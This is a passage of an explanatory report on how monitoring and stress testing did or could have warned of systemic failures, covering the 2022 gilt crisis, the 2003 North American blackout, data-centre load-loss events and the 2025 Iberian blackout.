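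The most valuable information came from conversations with fund managers, who could explain who would have to sell, how much and at what level. Market prices showed only that yields were rising at a record speed. The managers' estimate of £50 billion in sales was alarming because the market for these gilts normally handled about £12 billion a day. In the opening example, this would be like learning the ten funds' selling rules while the price was still above most of their triggers.

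The Bank could also respond immediately and on a large enough scale to matter, by offering to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts every weekday until 14 October. Hauser, a Bank official, explains that lending to the LDI funds instead would have added to their debt, and that pension funds were not well placed to borrow money and pass it on quickly. The Bank bought only £3.7 billion in the first six auctions because its promise to buy had reassured the market.

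Over the next two weeks, the Bank received much earlier warnings. Fund managers told it that the heaviest selling would probably come in the week of 10 October, when they would know how much money their investors could provide. The Bank therefore doubled the daily limit to £10 billion on 10 October, as Cunliffe (2022) explains in a second letter. The next day, it began buying gilts whose payments rise with inflation, which pension funds held in large amounts. It had known about trouble in that market since around 28 September but had never bought such bonds in its monetary operations, so its staff first had to prepare the systems.

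The Bank of England could have bought up to £90 billion of gilts over 13 days of auctions ending on 14 October. It bought about £19 billion, according to BQ Prime's *BOE To Outline End Of Emergency Gilt Purchases ‘Shortly’* (2022). The Bank's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* reports that it had sold all of these gilts by January 2023. By then the LDI funds had raised tens of billions of pounds in new capital and reduced their borrowing.

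### How far the four cases support monitoring

The gilt crisis is the best evidence for live monitoring, because the warnings reached an institution that could act within hours. But monitoring only limited the crisis. Larger buffers might have prevented it, and a better stress test could have shown the need for them. Without foreseeing the rise of 1.6 percentage points, the Bank could have used a reverse stress test to estimate how far yields would have to rise before LDI funds began selling more gilts than the market could absorb. A rise that large might have seemed unlikely in 2018, but supervisors could have weighed the risk against the cost of larger buffers.

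For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the evidence favours keeping a stress test up to date. Dexia's case supports checking official results against market prices, but a requirement based on total assets would have captured much of the same risk. SVB's supervisors already had monthly data on the bank's liquidity and an internal stress test that it was failing. Another indicator would have helped them little without a rule on when to act.

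The four cases are also a biased sample, since each is well known because something went wrong. This bias makes warning indicators look too good, as Boettiger and Hastings showed, and stress tests look too bad. A fair assessment of the 2011 European test would also count the banks that passed and remained sound.

Acharya and colleagues had market data for just over 50 of the 90 banks, so the riskiest quarter of their market-based ranking contained about 13, including Dexia. Another was Crédit Agricole, which reported a loss of €6.5 billion for 2012 but did not need a rescue like Dexia's. A supervisor who relied on the ranking in early 2011 would have had about a dozen banks besides Dexia to investigate, with no indication of which would fail first.

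Large SRISK figures have also not always been followed by a general crisis. The University of Lausanne reported a capital shortfall of €675 billion for 34 listed European banks in December 2015, which grew by €207 billion by June 2016, partly because of the Brexit vote. Some European banks later needed rescuing, but no crisis on the scale of 2008 or 2011 followed. SRISK estimates how much capital banks would need if a crisis came, not whether one will come, so these figures were not false forecasts. But if supervisors had treated them as an alarm, they would have demanded hundreds of billions of euros in capital for a crisis that did not happen.

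A list of crises that stress tests missed leaves out any that the tests helped prevent. In early 2009, American authorities tested the 19 largest banking groups and made ten of them raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury promised to provide the money if private investors would not, which allowed regulators to publish bad results. That capital may have prevented some bank failures, but nobody can say how many, because the government was also supporting the banks in other ways. Still, the 2009 test identified shortages of capital and made sure that banks filled them, which the European test of 2011 could not do.

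In 2023 the Bank of England responded to the gilt crisis by starting a more ambitious exercise, a system-wide exploratory scenario with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. It gave them all the same severe market shock and asked what each would do. It then worked out how their actions would affect one another and asked them to respond again. This includes reactions that ordinary stress tests tend to leave out, though firms may behave differently in a real crisis.

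The results, published in November 2024, showed that some investment funds expected to borrow more from banks during the shock than the banks were willing to lend. This mismatch would have been hard to detect in advance through live monitoring, because the funds had no need to ask for the loans in normal markets.

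## The 2003 blackout and the grid monitoring built after it

Grid operators have much faster instruments than bank supervisors. They receive readings every few seconds, and protective equipment can disconnect a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of eight American states and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. The operators had roughly an hour in which they might have prevented it, but for most of that time they did not know anything was wrong.

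### An afternoon without alarms

The official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, centres on FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control room relied on software that raised an alarm whenever a line failed or a reading passed its limit. The software stalled shortly after 14:14 without alerting the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The computer running the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer engineers received automatic pages, restarted the main computer at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen until a full restart early the next morning.

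A second safeguard was not working either. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the region, used software called a state estimator to work out the condition of every line from live readings and a model of the network. Contingency-analysis software then calculated which lines would overload if a line or power station failed next. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a bad result. An analyst turned off its automatic runs to find the fault and corrected it, but forgot to turn the runs back on before going to lunch. A second data error caused further delay, and the tools were not fully working again until 16:04.

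Contingency analysis is a stress test that runs on live data. The software starts from the monitored state of the grid and simulates failures one at a time. Operators had to keep the grid able to survive any one of these failures, and after losing a line or plant they had 30 minutes to restore that ability.

FirstEnergy then lost four of its main lines:

| Time | Line | Load compared with emergency rating | Time to the next loss |
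|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | 26 minutes |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | 10 minutes |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | 24 minutes |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | The cascade began |

The first three lines failed without being overloaded, because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss moved more power onto the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller lines around Akron began to fail too.

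Several people outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed signs of trouble. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called at 14:32 about a brief failure of the Star–South Canton line, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. At about 15:33, AEP's contingency analysis showed that Star–South Canton would overload if the Sammis–Star line failed. AEP asked PJM, the coordinator for the neighbouring region, to arrange a 350-megawatt (MW) cut in power transfers, and they were still discussing it when Star–South Canton failed for good. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called FirstEnergy three times between 15:36 and 15:46 about voltage swings, and on the last call warned that "you're going to have a bigger problem". At around 15:45, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

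### Forty minutes for people, seven for machines

The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have averted the blackout, but warned that by 15:46 even a large cut may have been too late. The operators therefore had 40 to 60 minutes after the first line failure to cut demand.

| Period | Length | What happened | What could still limit the damage |
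|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 to 15:46 | 40 minutes | Three main lines failed | Operators, by cutting demand |
| 15:46 to 16:05:57 | 20 minutes | Smaller lines failed around Akron | Perhaps operators, with a very large cut |
| 16:05:57 to 16:10:36 | Under 5 minutes | More lines failed, and the grid settled after each shift in power | Automatic protection |
| 16:10:36 to 16:13 | Under 3 minutes | The north-east broke away and split into islands | Automatic protection |

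If MISO's tools had been running every five minutes, they would have shown the danger by 15:10:41 at the latest, and a second run would have confirmed it by 15:15:41. That would have left about 30 minutes to decide and act before 15:46, which is about the shortest time in which British nuclear inspectors will rely on people to respond.

Cutting demand would also have been slow and unpopular. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send staff to disconnect the rest. The 1,500 MW was more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. An operator who prevented the blackout by cutting off that many customers could not have pointed to a blackout to justify the decision. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they cut demand under approved guidelines. An earlier cut could have been smaller, since the amount needed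 grew with each lost line.

More data would not have been enough, because MISO and AEP were already receiving accurate readings from FirstEnergy's system all afternoon. Around 15:00, MISO's contingency software listed several hundred possible violations, some of them in FirstEnergy's area, and the operators had to decide which ones mattered. The organisations also used different limits. FirstEnergy rated Sammis–Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while its neighbours used 950 for normal conditions, so one control room could treat a flow as acceptable when another would treat it as an overload.

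Better scenarios would have helped too. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy was operating very close to the permitted limits and that thorough planning studies could have revealed several ways for its system to fail. One was the loss of the Perry plant, for which investigators found no contingency plan.

### How protective relays spread the failure

A protective relay is a device that disconnects a line when its measurements suggest a short circuit. The most common type on long-distance lines works in four steps:

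1. It measures the voltage and current at one end of the line.
2. It divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, which falls sharply in a short circuit.
3. It compares the result with preset limits for three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and has no delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end, with a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond it and waits longer, as a backup in case another relay fails.
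4. If the impedance stays below a zone's limit for long enough, the relay opens the circuit breakers.

Heavy overload can produce the same relay reading as a distant short circuit. Just before the Sammis–Star line failed, the voltage at its Star end was about 91% of normal and the current was about 120% of the line's rating. The apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current, was therefore about 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current. The relay disconnected the line although there was no short circuit on it.

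The power that Sammis–Star had carried moved to other lines, where the same thing happened. Zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with similar settings, disconnected many of the key lines that failed in the next five minutes. Each relay disconnected its line as if there were a fault, which made the next overload worse. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

The same relays also protect lines and generators from damage, which would take far longer to repair than switching the equipment back on. Once the lines linking the north-east to the rest of the grid had opened, the failure could not spread further south or west. The Task Force criticized the relay settings, which engineers had chosen for individual lines and generators and never coordinated to contain a cascade.

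### Shedding load in stages

When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz, in North America). Under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers at preset frequencies to restore the balance. As a first approximation, before power stations respond, the frequency falls at

*rate of fall = 60 × shortfall / (2 × H × generating capacity)*

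where *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. Take an island that has just broken away with 10,000 MW of demand, 8,500 MW of generation, 10,000 MW of connected capacity and an *H* of 4 seconds. Its relays disconnect 700 MW of customers at 59.5 Hz, another 700 MW at 59.3 Hz and a third block at 59.1 Hz. Ignoring the short delay before the breakers open, the sequence is:

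| Time after separation | Frequency | Action | Remaining shortfall | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60.0 Hz | None | 1,500 MW | 1.13 Hz per second |
| 0.4 seconds | 59.5 Hz | First block off | 800 MW | 0.60 Hz per second |
| 0.8 seconds | 59.3 Hz | Second block off | 100 MW | 0.08 Hz per second |

The third stage is now more than two and a half seconds away. If the power stations can supply another 100 MW in that time, the island avoids a total blackout, with 14% of its customers disconnected.

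One badly chosen setting can undo this. Suppose a 1,000 MW power station in the island disconnects at 59.4 Hz to protect its turbines, after the first block of customers has been cut off but before the second. The shortfall jumps from 800 MW to 1,800 MW, and the frequency falls faster than it did at the start. The engineers who chose the turbine setting and those who chose the load-shedding stages may both have had sound reasons.

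Protection triggered by frequency could not have protected Cleveland before the cascade. Frequency is nearly the same across the eastern grid, and it stayed normal until 16:09 because total generation still matched total demand. The problem was local, with too few lines carrying too much power. A scheme triggered by low voltage might have reacted, but FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding.

### Schemes for the loss of a named line

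Some grids also have remedial action schemes, which carry out a prepared response to a specific event. For example, a power station might send 2,000 MW to a city over two lines that can each carry 1,200 MW. If one line fails, the other is overloaded by 800 MW. The scheme disconnects 800 MW of generators as soon as the breakers on either line open, without anyone having to diagnose the problem. Reserves elsewhere then replace the lost power.

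People choose the response in advance, as they do with a trading halt. Planners simulated the loss of each line, found the overload and chose the 800 MW. Relay zones and load-shedding stages come from similar studies of faults and islands.

A scheme can remove 800 MW from a healthy grid if a faulty signal shows a line as open. If the grid suffers a combination of failures that no planner simulated, the scheme may do nothing or make matters worse. Adding more schemes covers more combinations, but the schemes can then interfere with one another.

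### Sensors with a common clock

The Task Force recommended requiring data recorders with synchronised clocks. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) also have synchronised clocks, and they report live. Each PMU measures the size of the voltage and current and their timing within the alternating-current cycle, usually 30 or 60 times a second in North America. It time-stamps each measurement using satellite navigation signals, accurate to about a millionth of a second. The control systems of 2003 collected readings at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes.

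The time stamps must be accurate because engineers use them to compare the timing of the cycle at distant places. One cycle is 360 degrees and takes a sixtieth of a second, so a clock error of one thousandth of a second would shift the measured angle by about 22 degrees, while an error of one millionth of a second would shift it by only 0.02 degrees.

The difference in angle between two places shows how hard the connection between them is working:

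*power = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin(angle difference)*

*V₁* and *V₂* are the voltages, and *X* is the connection's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Suppose two identical parallel lines together carry half their theoretical maximum, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. If one fails, *X* doubles, and the other can carry the same power only at 90 degrees, which is the limit. An operator who watches the angle can see how close the connection is to its limit without knowing which line has failed, but needs a calculation like this one to find out what the next failure would do.

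PMUs also capture power swings, in which generators in one region speed up and slow down against those in another. The grid normally damps these swings, but if the damping disappears, they grow until relays disconnect the lines between the regions. Dagle's *What every power system engineer needs to know* reports that undamped swings occurred in the western North American blackout of 10 August 1996, which interrupted 30,489 MW of demand. The 2003 blackout interrupted 61,800 MW.

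Software estimates the damping from how quickly a swing shrinks:

*size after time t = starting size × exp(−decay rate × t)*

*damping ratio ≈ decay rate / (2π × swings per second)*

Suppose a power swing repeats every four seconds and its successive peaks are 100, 60 and 36 MW. Its decay rate is 0.13 per second and its damping ratio is about 8%. If the peaks are instead 100, 90 and 81 MW, the damping ratio is below 2%, and the swing still has more than half its original size after 20 seconds. A conventional system that took a reading every four seconds would measure this swing at the same point in each cycle, so its readings would not show the oscillation.

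One method, Prony analysis, fits a set of fading waves to the measurements recorded after a disturbance. Others use quiet periods, when small changes in demand keep the grid fluctuating slightly. A poorly damped swing produces a tall, narrow peak in the spectrum of those fluctuations. Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba (2013) note in *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* that such methods have difficulty with measurement noise, speed, accuracy and swings of similar frequency. Ten four-second swings take 40 seconds, so an estimate based on ten swings arrives too late for a cascade that runs for a few minutes. The estimate is more useful earlier, when operators can still reduce the power flowing between the regions.

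### Which measurements slow down first

Weak damping is a form of slow recovery, so the warning signs from the lake experiments should appear in grids too. Ghanavati and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with two generators and one large load. They increased the load step by step towards a Hopf bifurcation, where steady operation gives way to swings, and added small random changes in demand. The results depended heavily on what they measured:

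| Measurement | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage size | Rose gradually over the whole range | Rose clearly only very close to the tipping point |
| Voltage angle at the load | Rose gradually from about 60% of the normal load, but less strongly | No steady trend over most of the range |
| Generator angle and speed | No substantial rise, except perhaps very close to the tipping point | No steady trend over most of the range |

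This is because the measured quantities are involved to different degrees in the motion that is losing its damping. The relative activity of the voltages was between 0.15 and 0.17, while that of the generator speeds was 0.0001 or less.

In a companion study, *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013) examined voltage collapse in three small models and in larger simulated grids, including a standard 39-node model of New England. Voltage variance again gave a consistently early warning. Other signs sometimes appeared only when the grid was about to collapse.

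The records from 2003 are partly consistent with this. Generator speed determines the grid's frequency, and the Task Force found no unusual pattern in frequency before 16:09, even after comparing the day with the rest of August, so monitoring frequency alone would have given no warning. It is less clear whether the variance of voltage would have given one, because the failure began with tree contacts and sudden line losses, not with a slow rise in load.

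The simulations also used more data than operators could have collected between line failures in 2003. In the first study, Ghanavati and colleagues averaged 100 two-minute runs at each load level, or more than three hours of data, while FirstEnergy's main lines failed 10 to 26 minutes apart. Both studies assume that random changes in demand are almost independent of earlier ones, and the second says its authors knew of no measurements that tested this on real grids.

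### The data centres that left together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, traces the event to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Relays disconnected the line and then automatically switched it back on, because many faults clear by themselves, but this fault was still there. The relays made three attempts at each end of the line, which resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Each time, nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

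Data centres switch to batteries during such dips and normally return to grid power within moments. Many also have a control that counts the dips. After three within a minute, it typically moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid with it and stayed off for hours.

The relays cleared every fault correctly and the data centres protected their computers as designed, so this failure came entirely from how the two interacted. A joint study could have found the problem by comparing the timing of the reconnection attempts with the number of dips that the data centres would tolerate. Live monitoring could have given at most 16 seconds of warning.

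The grid easily absorbed the loss of 1,500 MW of demand. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, in line with the Task Force's rule of thumb for the eastern grid, which predicts a rise of about 0.047 Hz for a loss of that size. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators disconnected equipment that supports voltage to lower it.

A fault on 22 July 2026 had a larger effect. A badly fitted conductor came loose at 07:56:09, and abnormal-voltage alarms reached the control room six seconds later. At 07:56:33 about 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power, according to preliminary figures in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM explains that the sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW left the grid 67 seconds after the first group. Rising voltage that drove more equipment off the grid also contributed to the Iberian blackout of 2025. In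 the July event, PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss it has recorded, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an engineer who designs data-centre power systems for Amazon, blames standard designs that companies copied from site to site. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive, so operators choose sensitive settings. Those settings are right for a single building, but they harm the grid when every building responds to the same dip.

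### New rules for data centres

NERC first relied on advice, through a set of recommendations to the industry, a draft guideline in November 2025 that drew more than 800 comments, and a conference in February 2026 (NERC, 2026). In May 2026 it issued a stronger alert on modelling, monitoring, operating and protecting these loads, as an interim measure while it writes binding standards.

Texas moved faster. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reports that the state's regulator approved "ride-through" rules in July 2026, which require data centers to stay connected through specified disturbances. The rules took effect on 1 August.

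On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of 2026 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*). The October draft covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

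The first phase deals with connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models, including how each site responds to a disturbance. Minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027. Until planners have reliable data, they must guess how sites will respond. The Texas grid operator advises them to assume that a site with uncertain settings will disconnect, and stay off, if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. In Virginia in 2024, the first dip was deeper and longer than that, but most of the lost demand stayed connected until the third dip. A study based on the Texas assumption would have predicted a large loss but missed the dip-counting control that caused most of it.

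## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, rising voltage shut down the power grids of continental Spain and Portugal in Europe's first blackout of this kind. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Half an hour before the blackout, grid operators had noticed swings in power and voltage. They responded within minutes, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly, and the grid collapsed about 90 seconds later.

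The Spanish government published its account first, in Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also had a panel of 49 experts investigate. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and its conclusions in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the March report. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, but its members included staff of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, and of the CNMC, the Spanish regulator.

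### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both:

*surplus from a line = B × voltage² − X × current²*

*B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a busy line produces 100 units of reactive power and absorbs 100. At half the current it absorbs 25, which leaves a surplus of 75. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, and the higher voltage makes them produce even more reactive power.

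Power stations can absorb the surplus reactive power. Spanish rules required large conventional plants to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Wind and solar plants instead had to keep a fixed ratio between the reactive power they absorbed and the power they generated. If a solar plant generating 300 MW absorbs 60 units of reactive power, cutting its output to 200 MW reduces the absorption to 40 units, regardless of the voltage.

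High voltage can damage equipment, so a plant's protection system disconnects it from the grid when the voltage exceeds a set level. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output carry less power. Both effects raise the voltage for the remaining plants, just as each fund's sales in the opening example lowered the price for the other nine.

Spain's voltage limits left very little margin for error. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Power Magazine reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At Spain's upper limit, the grid was therefore no more than 5 kV below the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect.

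### Half an hour of swings and countermeasures

The voltage had fluctuated more than usual since about 10:30, and there had already been five small oscillations, or power swings, on the grid that morning. At 12:03 a much larger one began, with a swing every 1.6 seconds. Committee 28-A found that it moved the voltage at one substation in western Spain by almost 33 kV from peak to trough and took nearly five minutes to fade.

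A second oscillation followed at 12:19, with a swing about every five seconds. This was a known pattern in which the Spanish and Portuguese grids swing against the central European grid. It faded after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

Red Eléctrica called its French counterpart at 12:04, one minute into the first oscillation, and the two followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. By Committee 28-A's timings, the main measures were:

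| Measure | When | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Connected seven more 400 kV lines to tie the grid together | 12:07 to 12:25 | Up, because more lines shared the same power |
| Cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 MW | 12:07 and 12:20 | Up, because less power flowed through Spain |
| Disconnected eight shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | 12:04 to 12:24 | Up |
| Connected five shunt reactors | 12:26 to 12:28 | Down |

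The operators had good reason to disconnect the reactors, because the swings took the voltage at one substation below 375 kV. But once the swings had stopped, the grid had more lines connected, smaller flows and fewer reactors, all of which raised the voltage. A report described by Strategic Energy estimates that connecting lines produced about 2,400 units of extra reactive power that day, out of a margin of 3,300. That report is highly critical of Red Eléctrica, but the panel agrees that the measures raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

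Red Eléctrica also looked for another power station in the south that could control voltage. The fastest available plant needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:26 its owner confirmed that it would be ready at 14:00, but the grid collapsed at 12:33.

### From 12:32 to collapse

At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV and falling, so operators appeared to have less cause for concern than a few minutes earlier. This was misleading, as was the calm in the British bond market one Tuesday morning in 2022.

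Then several large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and so absorbed less reactive power. Small generators also shut down, including some rooftop solar panels. At one substation the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. The table combines the panel's figures for lost generation with Committee 28-A's more detailed timings:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to rise across the Spanish grid |
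| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected 928 MW |
| 12:33:18.4 | Voltage at one plant reached 443.8 kV, more than it had to withstand |
| 12:33:19.6 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.2 to 12:33:22.0 | Frequency fell through every load-shedding threshold |
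| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France opened |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage in mainland Spain reached zero |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power, and all of that absorption stopped at once. The next large loss came 19 seconds later, and another followed within about a second. By then, too many plants were disconnecting for anyone to establish the exact order.

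### Why load shedding could not stop it

As the frequency falls, Spain's automatic load shedding first stops pumped-storage plants from pumping water uphill, then disconnects other customers in six stages between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz. The pumps were using almost 3,000 MW during the incident. The frequency fell past all the thresholds in less than two seconds. The panel found that the schemes in both countries worked as designed.

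The automatic defences triggered by low frequency started too late for a failure driven by rising voltage. Power from France made up for the first losses of generation, so the frequency stayed close to 50 Hz while the voltage climbed. The frequency fell to the first threshold, 49.5 Hz, almost two seconds after the voltage had passed the level that plants were required to withstand.

Load shedding was also the wrong response, because high voltage was driving the generators off the grid. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines and increases their surplus of reactive power, so the shedding probably raised the voltage further. Committee 28-A lists readings at different sites of 456 kV during the shedding, 465 kV just after it and 485 kV less than a second later. Many neighbourhoods also have solar panels, so disconnecting those neighbourhoods removes generation along with demand.

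Some commentators blamed a lack of heavy spinning generators, whose inertia slows any fall in frequency. The panel tested this explanation in simulations and found that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's, even with much more inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control.

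The simulations also indicated that a larger reserve of reactive-power control could have prevented the cascade. Some of that reserve was unused at 12:32, when only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected and operators had to connect the rest by hand. They had recently connected five reactors in about two minutes, but the first large plant disconnected 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise.

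If the voltage had started 15 kV lower and risen at the same speed, the wider safety margin would have given the operators roughly another minute. That might have been enough to connect two or three reactors. Automatic switching could have acted during the first minute as well.

### What the operators could not see

Red Eléctrica's instruments detected the oscillations at once, but its voltage data were much less complete. Many solar and wind farms share a private network that joins the transmission grid through a transformer, and the voltage on the two sides can differ. When the Granada transformer disconnected because of overvoltage on its lower-voltage side, the transmission side was at 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). That was within even the stricter European range, so the operators' own reading did not indicate that the plants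 behind the transformer were about to disconnect.

They also had no live figure for the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, as pv magazine reports. Rooftop solar was almost invisible to them. The panel could link it to the rising voltage only because two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that convert solar output for the grid, supplied data afterwards.

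Grid monitoring also did not show how each plant's protection was set. Some plants disconnected below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Measuring the grid's voltage could not have revealed those settings beforehand, but a routine check after earlier unexplained disconnections might have. Plants had disconnected that same morning. In one case near Zaragoza, at about 11:10, Red Eléctrica recorded a high voltage, while the plant's owner said that low voltage was the cause.

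ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that even after the blackout, missing fault records kept investigators from establishing why some generators had disconnected.

Official thresholds were too slow to detect an event like this. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reprints the part of the panel's report that applies Europe's scale for classifying incidents. High voltage counts on that scale only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, it stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed. None of the earlier oscillations met the criteria for an incident either. An alarm that used the same limits would not have gone off until the plants began to disconnect.

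### Were the oscillations a warning?

Small oscillations are common, and the European grid usually damps them. The two after noon were larger than normal. According to Red Eléctrica, Spain had previously recorded only two severe oscillations of the local type, with frequency swings of up to 0.06 Hz. The one at 12:03 reached 0.07 Hz.

The 12:03 oscillation also came with a sign of slowing recovery. Red Eléctrica calculated that damping had suddenly dropped for the slower, Europe-wide pattern of oscillation that broke out 16 minutes later. This is close to what the theory of critical slowing down predicts, and it was useful. Operators strengthened the damping, and the second oscillation died away. They had reason to take the oscillation seriously, because a similar one in 2016 had split parts of the European grid from one another.

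But the blackout did not come from a growing oscillation. Low damping was a warning sign of that kind of failure while the grid was approaching a different one, and the measures taken against the oscillations reduced the grid's protection against the failure that occurred. The panel concludes that the oscillations helped create the conditions for the collapse but does not treat them as a direct cause. Counting them as a successful 30-minute warning would therefore be too generous.

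The voltage swings that began at 10:30 were more relevant and came two hours before the blackout. If Red Eléctrica had ordered the extra southern power station then, and it had taken the same hour and a half to start, it would have been running by noon. Companies told Committee 28-A about unstable voltage on at least four earlier days that year (31 January, 19 March, 22 April and 24 April), none of which ended in a blackout. An alarm on each of those days and on 28 April would have been right one time in five. The real share could be much lower, because nobody picked those days by a fixed rule. But starting one extra plant costs little compared with a national blackout, so even a fairly unreliable alarm could have been worth acting on.

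An even earlier sign was the shortage of plants able to control voltage. On the evening of 27 April, almost 17 hours before the collapse, one of the two such plants scheduled for the south-west broke down. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, scheduled a replacement for a few hours overnight, and in the morning it concluded from its security assessments that it did not need one for the rest of the day. EPRI, an American research institute, counted fewer large voltage-controlling generators online on 28 April than on any other day in recent years. EPRI's review was sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with an interest in blaming the grid operator, but the count is a simple measure that the operator could have known a day ahead.

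### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the blackout resulted from an accumulation of events far beyond the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single line or plant. This is true but a weak defence, because an N-1 test considers losses one at a time and so can miss a shared cause, such as high voltage, that disconnects many plants at once. A planner could have tested a rapid rise in voltage as a separate scenario.

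The government's investigation blamed "bad planning" by the grid operator and errors at conventional power plants, according to Carbon Brief. Sara Aagesen, the minister in charge, also said that some generators disconnected before the voltage had passed the legal limits, Strategic Energy reports.

Whether a plant broke the rules by disconnecting can depend on its age and on a single kilovolt in the measured voltage. ENTSO-E gives the last control-room reading before the Badajoz losses as 434.0 kV at the plants' connection and about 430 kV on the main substation equipment. A faster sensor recorded 435.4 kV, but Modern Power Systems notes that the disconnection itself may already have affected this value.

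The two investigations also describe the origin of the first oscillation differently. Committee 28-A singles out one solar plant in Badajoz whose output swung by about 70% while output from neighbouring plants stayed steady. The panel traces the oscillation to unstable power converters in an area of southern Spain and does not attribute it to one plant. These accounts are compatible, but a fault at one plant would be easier to fix than a weakness across a region.

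Red Eléctrica also had to defend its decision to set the direct-current link to France at a fixed export of 1,000 MW. At the height of the crisis, the other lines brought 4,609 MW into Spain while this link sent 802 MW out. Red Eléctrica says that the fixed setting is very effective against oscillations and did not cost Spain the support of the European grid. The figures mostly support the second claim, since the inflow was nearly six times the outflow, although the link still offset part of that support.

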